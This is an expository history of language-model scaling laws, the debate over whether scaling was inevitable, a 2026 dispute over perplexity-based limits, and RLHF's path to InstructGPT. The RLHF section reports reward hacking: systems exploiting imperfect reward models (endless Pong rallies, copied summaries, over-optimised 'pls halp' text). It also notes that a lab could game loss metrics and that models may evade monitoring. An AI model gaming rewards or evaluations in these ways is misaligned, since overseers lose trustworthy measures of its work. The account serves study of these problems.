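
OpenAI was the first to use the formulas in this way. The formulas supported its decision to build a giant model, but OpenAI did not follow them exactly. For GPT-3's training compute, about 3,600 petaflop-days, the fitted constants give an optimal size of roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on an adjustment for how many passages go into each training step. OpenAI built a model with 175 billion parameters and trained it on more text than the formulas called for.

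Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no theory to explain the laws, and called the relations with model size and compute "especially mysterious". They also found that the formulas would eventually contradict each other. If training text grows as slowly as their rule recommends, the compute formula at some point gives a lower loss than the text formula allows. They estimated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop-days and a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute, so OpenAI could justify the model with the formulas but could not safely extend them much further.

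### Chinchilla's correction

In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and training text was wrong. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Given a hundred times the compute, a developer following the 2020 rule would make the model 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as much text, while one following DeepMind's rule would increase both tenfold.

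To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 for each parameter. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia on a wide range of tasks. At 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute would have been enough to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

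Two papers from 2024 explain how the first team got a different answer. Tomer Porian and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 rule and then removed its errors one at a time. They found three:

- The 2020 team left out the cost of the network's final layer, which turns its calculations into probabilities for each token.
- It began each run with a warm-up period, during which adjustments start small and gradually grow, and this period was too long for small models.
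- It did not tune the training settings separately for each size of model.

After these corrections, Porian and colleagues' results agreed closely with DeepMind's. Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the difference to how the 2020 team reduced the size of adjustments towards the end of a training run, but Porian and colleagues found that changing this was not essential to reaching agreement.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced most of the difference to how the 2020 team counted parameters. The team left out the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, because this gave cleaner curves. These tables are a small fraction of a large model, but one small two-layer network in the study had about 400,000 counted parameters and about 6.6 million in its tables. Pearce and Song showed that if researchers count this way and study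 only small models, DeepMind's formula gives an exponent close to the 2020 one.

Kaplan and colleagues had warned in an appendix that they might have failed to tune some important setting. The mistake encouraged laboratories to build models that were larger and more expensive than necessary, but it didn't affect the finding that mattered most to funders, that loss falls predictably with compute. DeepMind's correction also advanced capabilities, because it let laboratories train better models with the same compute, and the smaller models it recommended were cheaper to run.

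### The authors and their reasons

Kaplan and McCandlish led the research, and Dario Amodei guided it throughout. Tom Brown and Alec Radford helped build the fast version of the transformer that the team used. Four of the ten authors (Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Dario Amodei) later founded Anthropic with Chris Olah and Jack Clark, who are thanked in the acknowledgements, and Daniela Amodei, who is not named in the paper. The team also thanked Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra was then at Open Philanthropy, and later that year she published a long draft forecast of AI progress based on how much compute a transformative system might need.

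Amodei and Brown had done safety research before they worked on the paper, while Kaplan had come to AI for other reasons. The paper makes no safety argument. Its discussion ends with ways to divide large models between chips, and with the suggestion that "big models may be more important than big data".

The safety reason comes from the founders' later recollection that forecasts were meant to make people take the risks seriously. The team's earlier work gives this some support. Karen Hao reports that one of Amodei's teams developed the scaling laws after working on what OpenAI called "OpenAI's Law", a measurement of how quickly the field was increasing its use of compute. The team seems to have been trying to forecast, since it first measured the growth in compute and then how additional compute improved performance.

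If AI improves along a predictable curve, academics, funders and governments need to see that curve to prepare, so it makes sense to publish it. Richard Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that the paper did a lot to wake academic researchers up to the plausibility of AGI.

However, rival laboratories could also read the paper, which gave them a reason to spend money and a way to decide how to spend it. The formulas were also more useful to investors than to people planning for danger. They predict only a model's loss, which is enough for an investor who mainly wants to know that a larger model will be better, but doesn't show when a model will be able to do a particular dangerous thing. Kaplan and colleagues themselves compared loss to economic growth, which can be smooth while giving no indication of which technologies will appear, and warned that smooth improvement might hide sudden changes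 in ability.

Since the release, people have claimed that OpenAI held the paper back for about six months and that Amodei opposed publishing it. The paper gives some support to the first claim. According to a footnote, a study by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues with similar predictions appeared "after this work was completed". That study came out in September 2019, so the team had finished its research at least four months before it published. A six-month delay is therefore possible, but the footnote gives no reason for the gap, and writing up and checking the results could account for much of it.

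The claim that Amodei opposed publication is harder to assess. He is an author of the paper, and Ngo's essay *What just happened?* describes him as the person who released it. He could still have argued against publishing it before then. He had kept at least one earlier argument for scaling private, a long document from around 2018 about what he called the "big blob of compute". But without a record from the time, the claim remains hearsay.

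Delaying the paper further would probably have achieved little by itself. OpenAI had the results while Microsoft was still building the computer for GPT-3, so the delay did not slow OpenAI. The GPT-3 paper, released four months after this one, showed the same trend continuing in much larger models. OpenAI would have had to withhold both papers to keep the trend from competitors, and other researchers were already publishing similar findings.

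### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using the same quantity to slow AI down. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI methods draw on the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large dataset, and that progress in prediction is therefore what to watch. He released OpenAI's own figures, though he acknowledged they would help competitors.

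The figures are the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) for 13 models. OpenAI measured them on text from its own code, so they are not comparable with those from 2020. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Ajeya Cotra, who was thanked in the 2020 paper, analysed the figures with colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

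Pachocki suggested that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how intelligent AI becomes, with safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

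Loss has one clear advantage over compute as the basis for a limit, because a cap on loss would also catch progress that comes from better methods. The 2020 formulas describe a fixed method, and a better method gives a lower loss for the same compute. A statement by McCandlish, by then Anthropic's chief architect, illustrates how much this matters. According to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is at most about 320 times as much as GPT-3 took.

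But loss covers only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, even though the models became far more capable. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

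Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first stage, but he thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, sets out these drawbacks with his figures.

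His first objection was that loss misses gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, another OpenAI model, but scored 137 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Lorica (2026) gives a similar example in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4o had roughly the same loss as o3 but scored only 127.

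Kaplan also argued that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to some tokens that occur in the text. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

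His last concern was that a limit on the first stage would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that don't behave as people intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. He proposed also tracking the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

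Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3 is strong evidence that a loss limit is not enough by itself, but weaker evidence against using one alongside other limits. Pachocki had already listed progress outside the first stage among the difficulties with his proposal. Larsen and colleagues think reinforcement learning on today's models might already be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit held, and could then advance very quickly if someone broke or relaxed it. They would still support the limit as it stands if a reasonable third party enforced it, because companies could improve a flawed standard once they had one.

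## Who discovered that scale works

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published power laws for language models in 2017, two years before Kaplan and McCandlish's team at OpenAI published theirs, and a few people had argued since the 1990s that AI mostly needed cheaper computers. If several groups were about to reach the same conclusion, OpenAI's safety researchers may have changed the course of AI much less than their prominence suggests.

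### Multiple discovery

When two or more people reach the same result independently, sociologists call it a multiple discovery. For example, Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours before his rival Elisha Gray, according to the writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025). In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. According to the summary in AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any single inventor.

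On this view, an inventor's personal impact is how much sooner the invention arrives. Bell may have given people the telephone a little earlier, but without him they would have had Elisha Gray's.

The sociologist Robert Merton made a more careful claim in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had identified well. Historians know who solved a problem but rarely how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how many people must work on it before a solution becomes likely. If only a few are trying, losing one of them could mean a long delay. Merton also pointed out that scientists often overlook a published discovery until somebody makes it again, so a later discoverer may be the one who gets others to use it. He described a genius as equivalent to a considerable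 number of lesser scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries.

Potter notes that long lists of multiples don't reveal how often multiple discovery happens. Matt Clancy tries to estimate that rate in *How common is independent discovery?*. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a bolder claim that Merton made in 1961, that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples. This is very hard to test, because anyone can say of a discovery made once that somebody else would have made it later.

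### Moravec, Legg and Sutskever

Accounts of who discovered scaling tend to treat four achievements as one: noticing that AI improves with more computing power, measuring the improvement, believing it will continue, and getting the money to act on that belief.

In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that AI research had "marked time" for 30 of its first 50 years because its computers were too weak, as the pseudonymous essayist Gwern recounts in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). Based on the falling price of hardware, Moravec predicted that a machine costing about $1,000 would have roughly the power of a lizard's or mouse's brain in the 2010s, and of a human brain in the 2020s. He expected supercomputers to reach these levels much earlier, but thought their owners would reserve them for more prestigious work such as physics simulations. People in AI safety later called this kind of situation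 a compute overhang, in which a new method could suddenly exploit computing power that was already available.

Gwern also names Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, among the few early believers. They remained few for a long time. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo recalls a 2019 talk in which Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team, on similar grounds, that AGI might be about six years away. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody there except Legg was sympathetic.

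Ilya Sutskever saw the effect of scale firsthand when he helped build AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. It was trained on just two graphics cards. He later said that the ideas had all existed already, but the field had lacked data, compute and "conviction", meaning confidence that known methods would work with enough data and compute.

### Baidu's measurements

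The earlier work didn't show how much improvement to expect. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu set out to measure it in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They took some of the best systems in four fields and divided each training set into portions, each about twice as large as the one before. For each portion, they searched for the model size that did best and plotted its error against the amount of data. The experiments ran on many graphics chips and would have taken about 50 years on one.

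In every field the error followed a power law:

| Task | Measure of error | Exponent | Cut in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | Loss per word | 0.066 | 14% |
| Predicting characters | Loss per character | 0.094 | 19% |
| Translating German into English | Share of tokens wrong | 0.128 | 26% |
| Recognising speech | Share of characters wrong | 0.299 | 50% |
| Classifying images | Share of images wrong | 0.309 | 51% |

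Two different kinds of network had almost the same exponent for predicting words. A better design lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper, so a laboratory would have to keep adding data to keep improving. Hestness and colleagues said good new designs came from "unreliable epiphany" and recommended larger datasets and more computation as the lower-risk way to make progress. They also suggested using the curves to estimate how much compute a given accuracy would require.

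This was most of what OpenAI reported in 2020. The main things missing were a formula for compute itself and a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and text. Baidu's language models also used an older design, the recurrent network, which reads text one piece at a time and is harder to train on many chips at once. But people did notice the study. A 2018 review with the same title, *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically*, said the results could affect company strategies.

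Several groups measured the trend. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), by Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues, came out shortly before OpenAI's study. It measured the effects of data and model size together and listed several earlier papers with power laws for data. The discoveries were not completely independent, however. Hestness and colleagues cited an earlier power law from Deep Speech 2, a Baidu speech recogniser that made fewer errors as its training data grew. Dario Amodei had worked on that system at Baidu before he joined Google. Baidu's work is the best evidence that others would have found the scaling laws without Amodei, but it built partly on his work.

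### Believing that it would continue

Amodei drew a much broader conclusion than Baidu's researchers did. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 interview *Dario Amodei*, he said he had argued in an unpublished document, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", that clever techniques matter very little. He listed seven things that do matter: compute, data quantity, data quality and breadth, length of training, a goal that the system can keep pursuing at any scale, and two technical conditions that keep the calculations stable. The document covered robotics and game-playing as well as language.

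Amodei told Patel that he held this view in 2017, but also that he wrote the document when GPT-1 had just come out, which would put it in 2018, the date Ngo gives. The discrepancy is small, and *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* doubts that Amodei has revised his old opinions to fit events. Amodei also admitted that he was less certain than his later reputation suggests. When he saw the scaling results in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that the trend would lead where he hoped.

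Richard Sutton, a professor at the University of Alberta, made nearly the same argument in public. He posted "The Bitter Lesson" on his website on 13 March 2019, according to Neuron Makers' *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that the main lesson of 70 years of AI research was that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end. Sutton based his argument on history, and Kaplan and colleagues provided quantitative evidence ten months later.

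After GPT-3 appeared, Gwern stated the strongest version of the scaling hypothesis. It holds that intelligence comes from simple units and learning rules applied to varied experience at enormous scale, so once researchers have a design that scales, enlarging it will produce more sophisticated behaviour. Gwern was at first a sceptic who expected the gains to start shrinking before models reached 100 billion parameters, and knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively what GPT-3 could do.

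In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei said that he and his later co-founders were "among the first to recognize" scaling laws in 2019 and 2020. This overstates their role in measuring the trend, since Baidu had published its results in 2017. But it is a fair description of their belief in the trend, because hardly anyone else was prepared to risk a laboratory on it.

### Who was willing to pay

Google had invented the transformer and had the chips to do what OpenAI did. Gwern notes that GPT-3 used only about twice the compute that OpenAI estimated for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that Google's DeepMind had announced in 2017.

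Gwern's explanation is that Google's researchers did not believe in scaling as Sutskever and Amodei did. Google Brain preferred work with practical uses in the near future. DeepMind would spend heavily on a method already shown to work, but thought that general intelligence required finding the right algorithms one at a time, as if rebuilding the brain piece by piece. OpenAI had less money and fewer people, so it had little chance of beating DeepMind that way and more reason to bet everything on a different approach. It created a company that could take investment to pay for this.

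### "Someone else would have done it"

People who worked on GPT-3 could say in their defense that the same thing would have happened without them, and they had a good deal of evidence. Baidu had published the scaling trend, and hardware was getting cheaper every year. Baidu's curves came from recurrent networks. Gwern thinks even those would probably have worked at GPT-3's scale, though at much greater expense, so the result did not depend on one lucky design.

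Other companies were building larger models too. Nvidia's Megatron had 8 billion parameters in September 2019, and Microsoft's Turing-NLG had 17 billion in February 2020, about eleven times as many as GPT-2 a year earlier. At that pace, somebody would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021. Google's chatbot Meena, announced in January 2020, had already used about a third as much compute as GPT-3.

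But the pace depended partly on OpenAI. Nvidia based Megatron heavily on GPT-2, and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI the year before. In late October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern observed that no other ordinary model had passed 17 billion parameters. Five months is a short time to plan and train such a model, but the absence of one suggests that nobody else had one nearly ready.

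Karen Hao goes further and rejects the claim that scaling was inevitable. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China, however talented, could have raised a billion dollars for the technology without a clear picture of the product and its uses. She concluded that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not invest heavily in scaling until after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

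This is true of the billions, but not of smaller sums. Ben Cottier studied how other organisations came to build models like GPT-3 in *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (2022). He set the threshold at 10²³ training operations in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* and found nine such models besides GPT-3, all from before ChatGPT, including Chinese, Korean and Israeli ones. Each probably cost between $1 million and $10 million to train. Gwern wrote in *Scaling hypothesis revisited* that by May 2022 DeepMind and Google Brain were prioritising scale and Facebook was releasing its own version of GPT-3.

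All nine came after GPT-3, though, so they show that companies could copy it, but not whether companies would have built such a model unprompted. Gwern quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the most important secret about the atomic bomb was that it could be built. Scientists approach a problem quite differently once they know it has an answer, and AI companies knew this after GPT-3.

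Ngo raises a different objection, with the launch of ChatGPT in mind. He argues that the people most likely to have done the work otherwise were also safety-motivated researchers telling themselves the same thing. DeepMind's language models, an obvious candidate for what would have existed without GPT-3, are an example. Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that colleagues began enlarging them soon after he arrived from OpenAI in October 2019, to use them in alignment schemes. GPT-3 then added "an organizational push".

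Suppose two teams can each build a model this year, and nobody else can for another two years. Each team can truthfully say that stopping alone would change nothing. But if both stopped, the model would arrive two years later, so together they are responsible for the full two-year difference. Ngo therefore suggests that people choose as if they were deciding for a much wider group, including everyone likely to reason as they do.

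The two groups overlapped because people who feared very capable AI had usually concluded that it might arrive fairly soon, and belief in scaling was one of the main reasons for thinking so. Legg, Leike and Amodei all held both views. The community that worried most about AI therefore supplied an unusually large share of the people willing to build large models, though not all of them. Sutskever's enthusiasm for large networks went back to AlexNet, and Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had their own reasons for training bigger models. If every safety researcher had refused to help, scaling would still have happened, though probably later.

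### Estimates of the delay

Cottier, who did his research for the think tank Rethink Priorities, tried to work out how much later. He estimated that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected, with a 90 per cent range of 5 to 17 months. The figure is a weighted average of three estimates:

| Basis | Expected date of GPT-3 | Months after actual publication | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
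| Average trend in training compute | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| Same trend, allowing for unusually large projects | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| Remark by a researcher at an AI safety laboratory | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

The first estimate contributes about seven and a half of the 11 months, and Cottier thought its date was probably too late, because it is a prediction for a typical model but GPT-3 was one of the most expensive. Without it, the other two average about five months. The researcher's remark was an offhand guess that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories towards scaling about a year early. The average of all three looks more precise than such rather weak evidence justifies, and the date when experts expected a model is not necessarily when somebody would have built one.

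Cottier thought that GPT-3 most likely came early because OpenAI was willing and able to spend more on compute, and that its willingness probably put it ahead of Google in particular. If so, the most important choices were Amodei's insistence on a single very large model and the decision by Sutskever, Brockman and Altman to back him. The colleagues who wanted smaller steps would have used the same method and scaling laws, and might well have reached GPT-3's size at about the time the trend predicted.

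Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up language-model work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a range of 1 to 18. He could not tell how much of the speedup came from inside information, the paper, or the excitement after the public began using the model. Both estimates cover only GPT-3 and leave out the money and talent that its success later drew into the field.

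## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, from a simulated backflip to InstructGPT

Scaling had several discoverers, but the modern form of RLHF came from a small group of safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Reinforcement learning normally requires a programmer to write the reward as a formula, and they wanted to fix this weakness. A formula works for a video game with a score, but nobody knows a good one for scrambling an egg. A slightly wrong formula can lead to the reward hacking that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had warned about.

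### What Christiano wanted

Paul Christiano first wrote about this approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He wanted to have people rate a system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, then train the system to take the actions they rated highly, so nobody would have to write down what humans value.

In 2021 he told the podcaster Daniel Filan that machines might one day do virtually all important intellectual work, and compared a failure of alignment to having ten bad employees for every human being. The default failure he pictured was gradual. People would understand less and less of what was going on, like a rich person who keeps giving orders and can't find out why nothing happens.

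Supervisors in that position can't just look at a piece of work and say whether it is good. Christiano expected plain human feedback to run into this problem, and possibly to fail because of it. By about 2018 he and two other researchers had each proposed a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do:

- *Iterated amplification* (Christiano): a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of a model, a new model learns to imitate the answers, and the cycle repeats with the better model.
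- *Debate* (Geoffrey Irving): two models argue for different answers, and a person who could not have found the right one alone decides which made the better case.
- *Recursive reward modelling* (Jan Leike): people use models that they have already trained with feedback to help them judge a more capable model.

All of these need a system that can learn from slow, expensive human judgements. Christiano later recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought even that was impractical, so they weren't interested in the harder problems beyond it. He decided to show that the basic method worked. He considered using a program in place of human judges, but Amodei, his manager, convinced him that using real people would make the demonstration more compelling.

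### How the method works

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out a procedure that later work on language models kept almost unchanged:

1. *Collect comparisons.* The system produces two or more outputs, and a person picks the best. People are more consistent at this than at giving marks.
2. *Fit a reward model.* A separate neural network learns to score outputs so that the ones people picked tend to score higher.
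3. *Optimise against the reward model.* The system produces many more outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

The savings come from the reward model, which can score millions of outputs after people have compared a few thousand. To turn scores into predictions about people's choices, the researchers used a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

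P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r is the score, and the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the first output scores 1.5 and the second 0.5, the formula gives 4.48 / (4.48 + 1.65), a 73 per cent chance that a person prefers the first. Elo ratings in chess predict the winner of a game in a similar way.

The reward model's loss on this example is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks the first output, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the person picks the second. Training lowers the average loss, as it does for a language model that predicts words. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which would lower the 73 per cent in this example to 71.

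The last step needs a brake when the system is a language model. A reward model has learned from a limited range of text, and its scores become unreliable on anything very different. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from the original model, an idea they took from earlier research:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

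In this formula, x is the prompt and y is the response. The model in training gives the response a probability of π(y|x), the original model gives it ρ(y|x), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made a response 20 times as likely as it was under the original model. The penalty is 0.1 × ln 20, or about 0.3, so a score of 1.5 drops to 1.2.

Under this rule, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β), so its output depends heavily on β. If β is 1, scoring one point more than another response multiplies a response's odds against it by 2.7. If β is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and even a small error in the reward model can determine most of the output.

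### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano and colleagues cited a long line of earlier research on learning from human comparisons. They said they followed the same basic approach as Riad Akrour and others, who had used it on much simpler control problems. Christiano's team scaled it up to train simulated robots with dozens of moving parts and neural networks that played Atari video games.

Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then compared pairs of clips that lasted a second or two. The researchers withheld the real score from the system and used it only for evaluation. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough for the system to do nearly as well as one trained on the real score.

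On seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, the results were mixed. In Q*bert the system never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro it beat a standard method that used the real score. A beginner rarely overtakes another car by accident, so it scores almost no points, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

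The backflip had no existing score, so the researchers themselves compared 900 pairs of clips of a one-legged simulated robot, which took them less than an hour. The robot learned to flip, land upright and do it again. Across all the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the systems did. The team estimated that an Atari game took about $36 of human labour at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing, which gave Christiano an answer to people who thought human feedback was too expensive.

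When the team collected all its comparisons at the start of training, a system playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies. The early comparisons had taught the reward model only part of the goal, and the system became very good at that part. To prevent this, people have to keep comparing new behaviour as the system changes.

### From robots to language

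Christiano and Alec Radford tried the method on a language model in mid-2017, before the transformer was available to them, and the results did not justify a larger attempt. Irving, who joined OpenAI at about that time, was more convinced that alignment should be studied through language. He built a bigger team in 2018, and the team had a usable model in GPT-2.

Ziegler and colleagues began with an easy task, in which workers at the data company Scale AI read an excerpt from a book and picked the happiest, or the most vividly descriptive, of four continuations. People preferred the continuations of a model trained on 5,000 of these choices to the original model's 86 per cent of the time.

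Summaries went less well. After 60,000 choices, the model was mostly copying, lifting whole sentences 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. The workers preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to the posters' own 96 per cent of the time, but they liked a program that simply copied the first three sentences even better. The workers had been told to mark down inaccuracy but had been told nothing about copying, and a copied sentence is very quick to check.

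So the model had learned what its judges rewarded rather than what the researchers wanted. The researchers warned that it was "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who had trained it, since training rewards the model for exploiting their habits. The model failed in this way on a task that any careful reader can judge, but Christiano was mainly concerned with tasks that even careful readers can't judge.

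In the same project, a programming error reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so training pushed a model towards the text people liked least while keeping it fluent. The instructions had told workers to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and found out only when it had finished.

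### Optimising too hard

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, mostly fixed the copying. They collected comparisons in large batches, gave the labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a chat room. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

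With 64,832 comparisons, the method also worked much better. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model to those written by the original posters 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained to imitate human summaries, the figure was only 43 per cent. Part of the gain came from the new models writing longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred those from the team's 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65 per cent of the time.

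The researchers then deliberately trained a series of models with weaker and weaker penalties for straying from the original model, using an earlier version of the reward model. Summaries improved at first. Then people began to like them less while the predicted scores stayed high. Eventually, the summaries that the reward model rated higher were the ones people liked less.

One post came from a 28-year-old man in San Jose who wanted to learn gymnastics. Its over-optimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Many of the other over-optimised summaries also described somebody as stubborn, called for a change of "policy" and ended with "pls halp". The reward model evidently gave high scores to summaries with such phrases.

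This contributed to safety research by giving researchers a measured example of reward hacking against a learned goal, and by showing that more optimisation against an imperfect reward model eventually makes the results worse. But the findings are also useful to anyone who wants to sell a model trained this way, because they need to know when to stop optimising.

### InstructGPT and the customers

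GPT-3 continued text, which is often not what a user wants. Given a request to explain something, it might produce a list of similar requests, because such lists are common on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used RLHF to train GPT-3 to follow instructions.

About 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and the team first trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each of 33,000 prompts, which was efficient because a ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The team trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on the rankings. It then used PPO, an algorithm that John Schulman of OpenAI had helped develop, to train the language model on 31,000 further prompts to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly.

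This training made the model worse on some standard tests, such as translation and answering questions about a passage. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that developers would avoid any safety method with a high tax. They recovered most of the lost performance by mixing ordinary text prediction into the last stage of training.

Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. On tasks that required the model to stick to a given text, it made things up in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. It also learned some bad habits from the labellers' feedback. Labellers had instructions to reward humility, which may be why the model refused to predict what a cannonball would do to a pumpkin. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model accepted the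 false premise and offered several explanations.

The best-known result is that labellers preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to plain GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They still preferred the smaller model when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully chosen prompt with examples. Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* mistakenly describes the larger model as one that had already learned from the contractors' answers. The researchers did train a 175-billion-parameter model on those answers alone, but they used it as the baseline for scoring all the others.

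The small model was trained with both the contractors' answers and reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from its win how much each contributed. But when both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT about 73 per cent of the time over the model that had only imitated answers, so reinforcement learning did add something substantial.

Beth Barnes, who had helped OpenAI hire labellers for the summary experiments, objects that such comparisons probably make InstructGPT look better than it is, because it was trained to please labellers. To test for this, Ouyang and colleagues had hired a new group of labellers who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. They also trained reward models on data from four-fifths of the labellers and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was only slightly lower for the held-out labellers,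 at 70 per cent compared with 72 per cent for those whose data was used in training.

These checks show that the model hadn't merely learned the quirks of 40 individuals. But the new group came from the same two hiring companies, so the checks could miss habits that all such workers share. The labellers also had to guess what each user wanted, because none of them had written the customers' prompts.

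### Where a safety method became a product method

The algorithm changed little between 2017 and 2022. What changed was the behaviour that people judged:

| Year | System | What people judged | Who chose the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Simulated robots and Atari players | Clips of one or two seconds | Researchers |
| 2019 | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | Story continuations and summaries | Researchers |
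| 2020 | Models like GPT-3, up to 6.7 billion parameters | Summaries of Reddit posts | Researchers |
| 2022 | GPT-3, up to 175 billion parameters | Answers to requests of all kinds | Mostly OpenAI's customers |

Christiano later recalled that after the 2020 study the method seemed ready for production, and that some of his team began applying it to OpenAI's products under Ryan Lowe. The new prompts for this work came mainly from customers trying early InstructGPT models on a test page. Christiano left at the start of 2021 to return to theory, and Leike took over.

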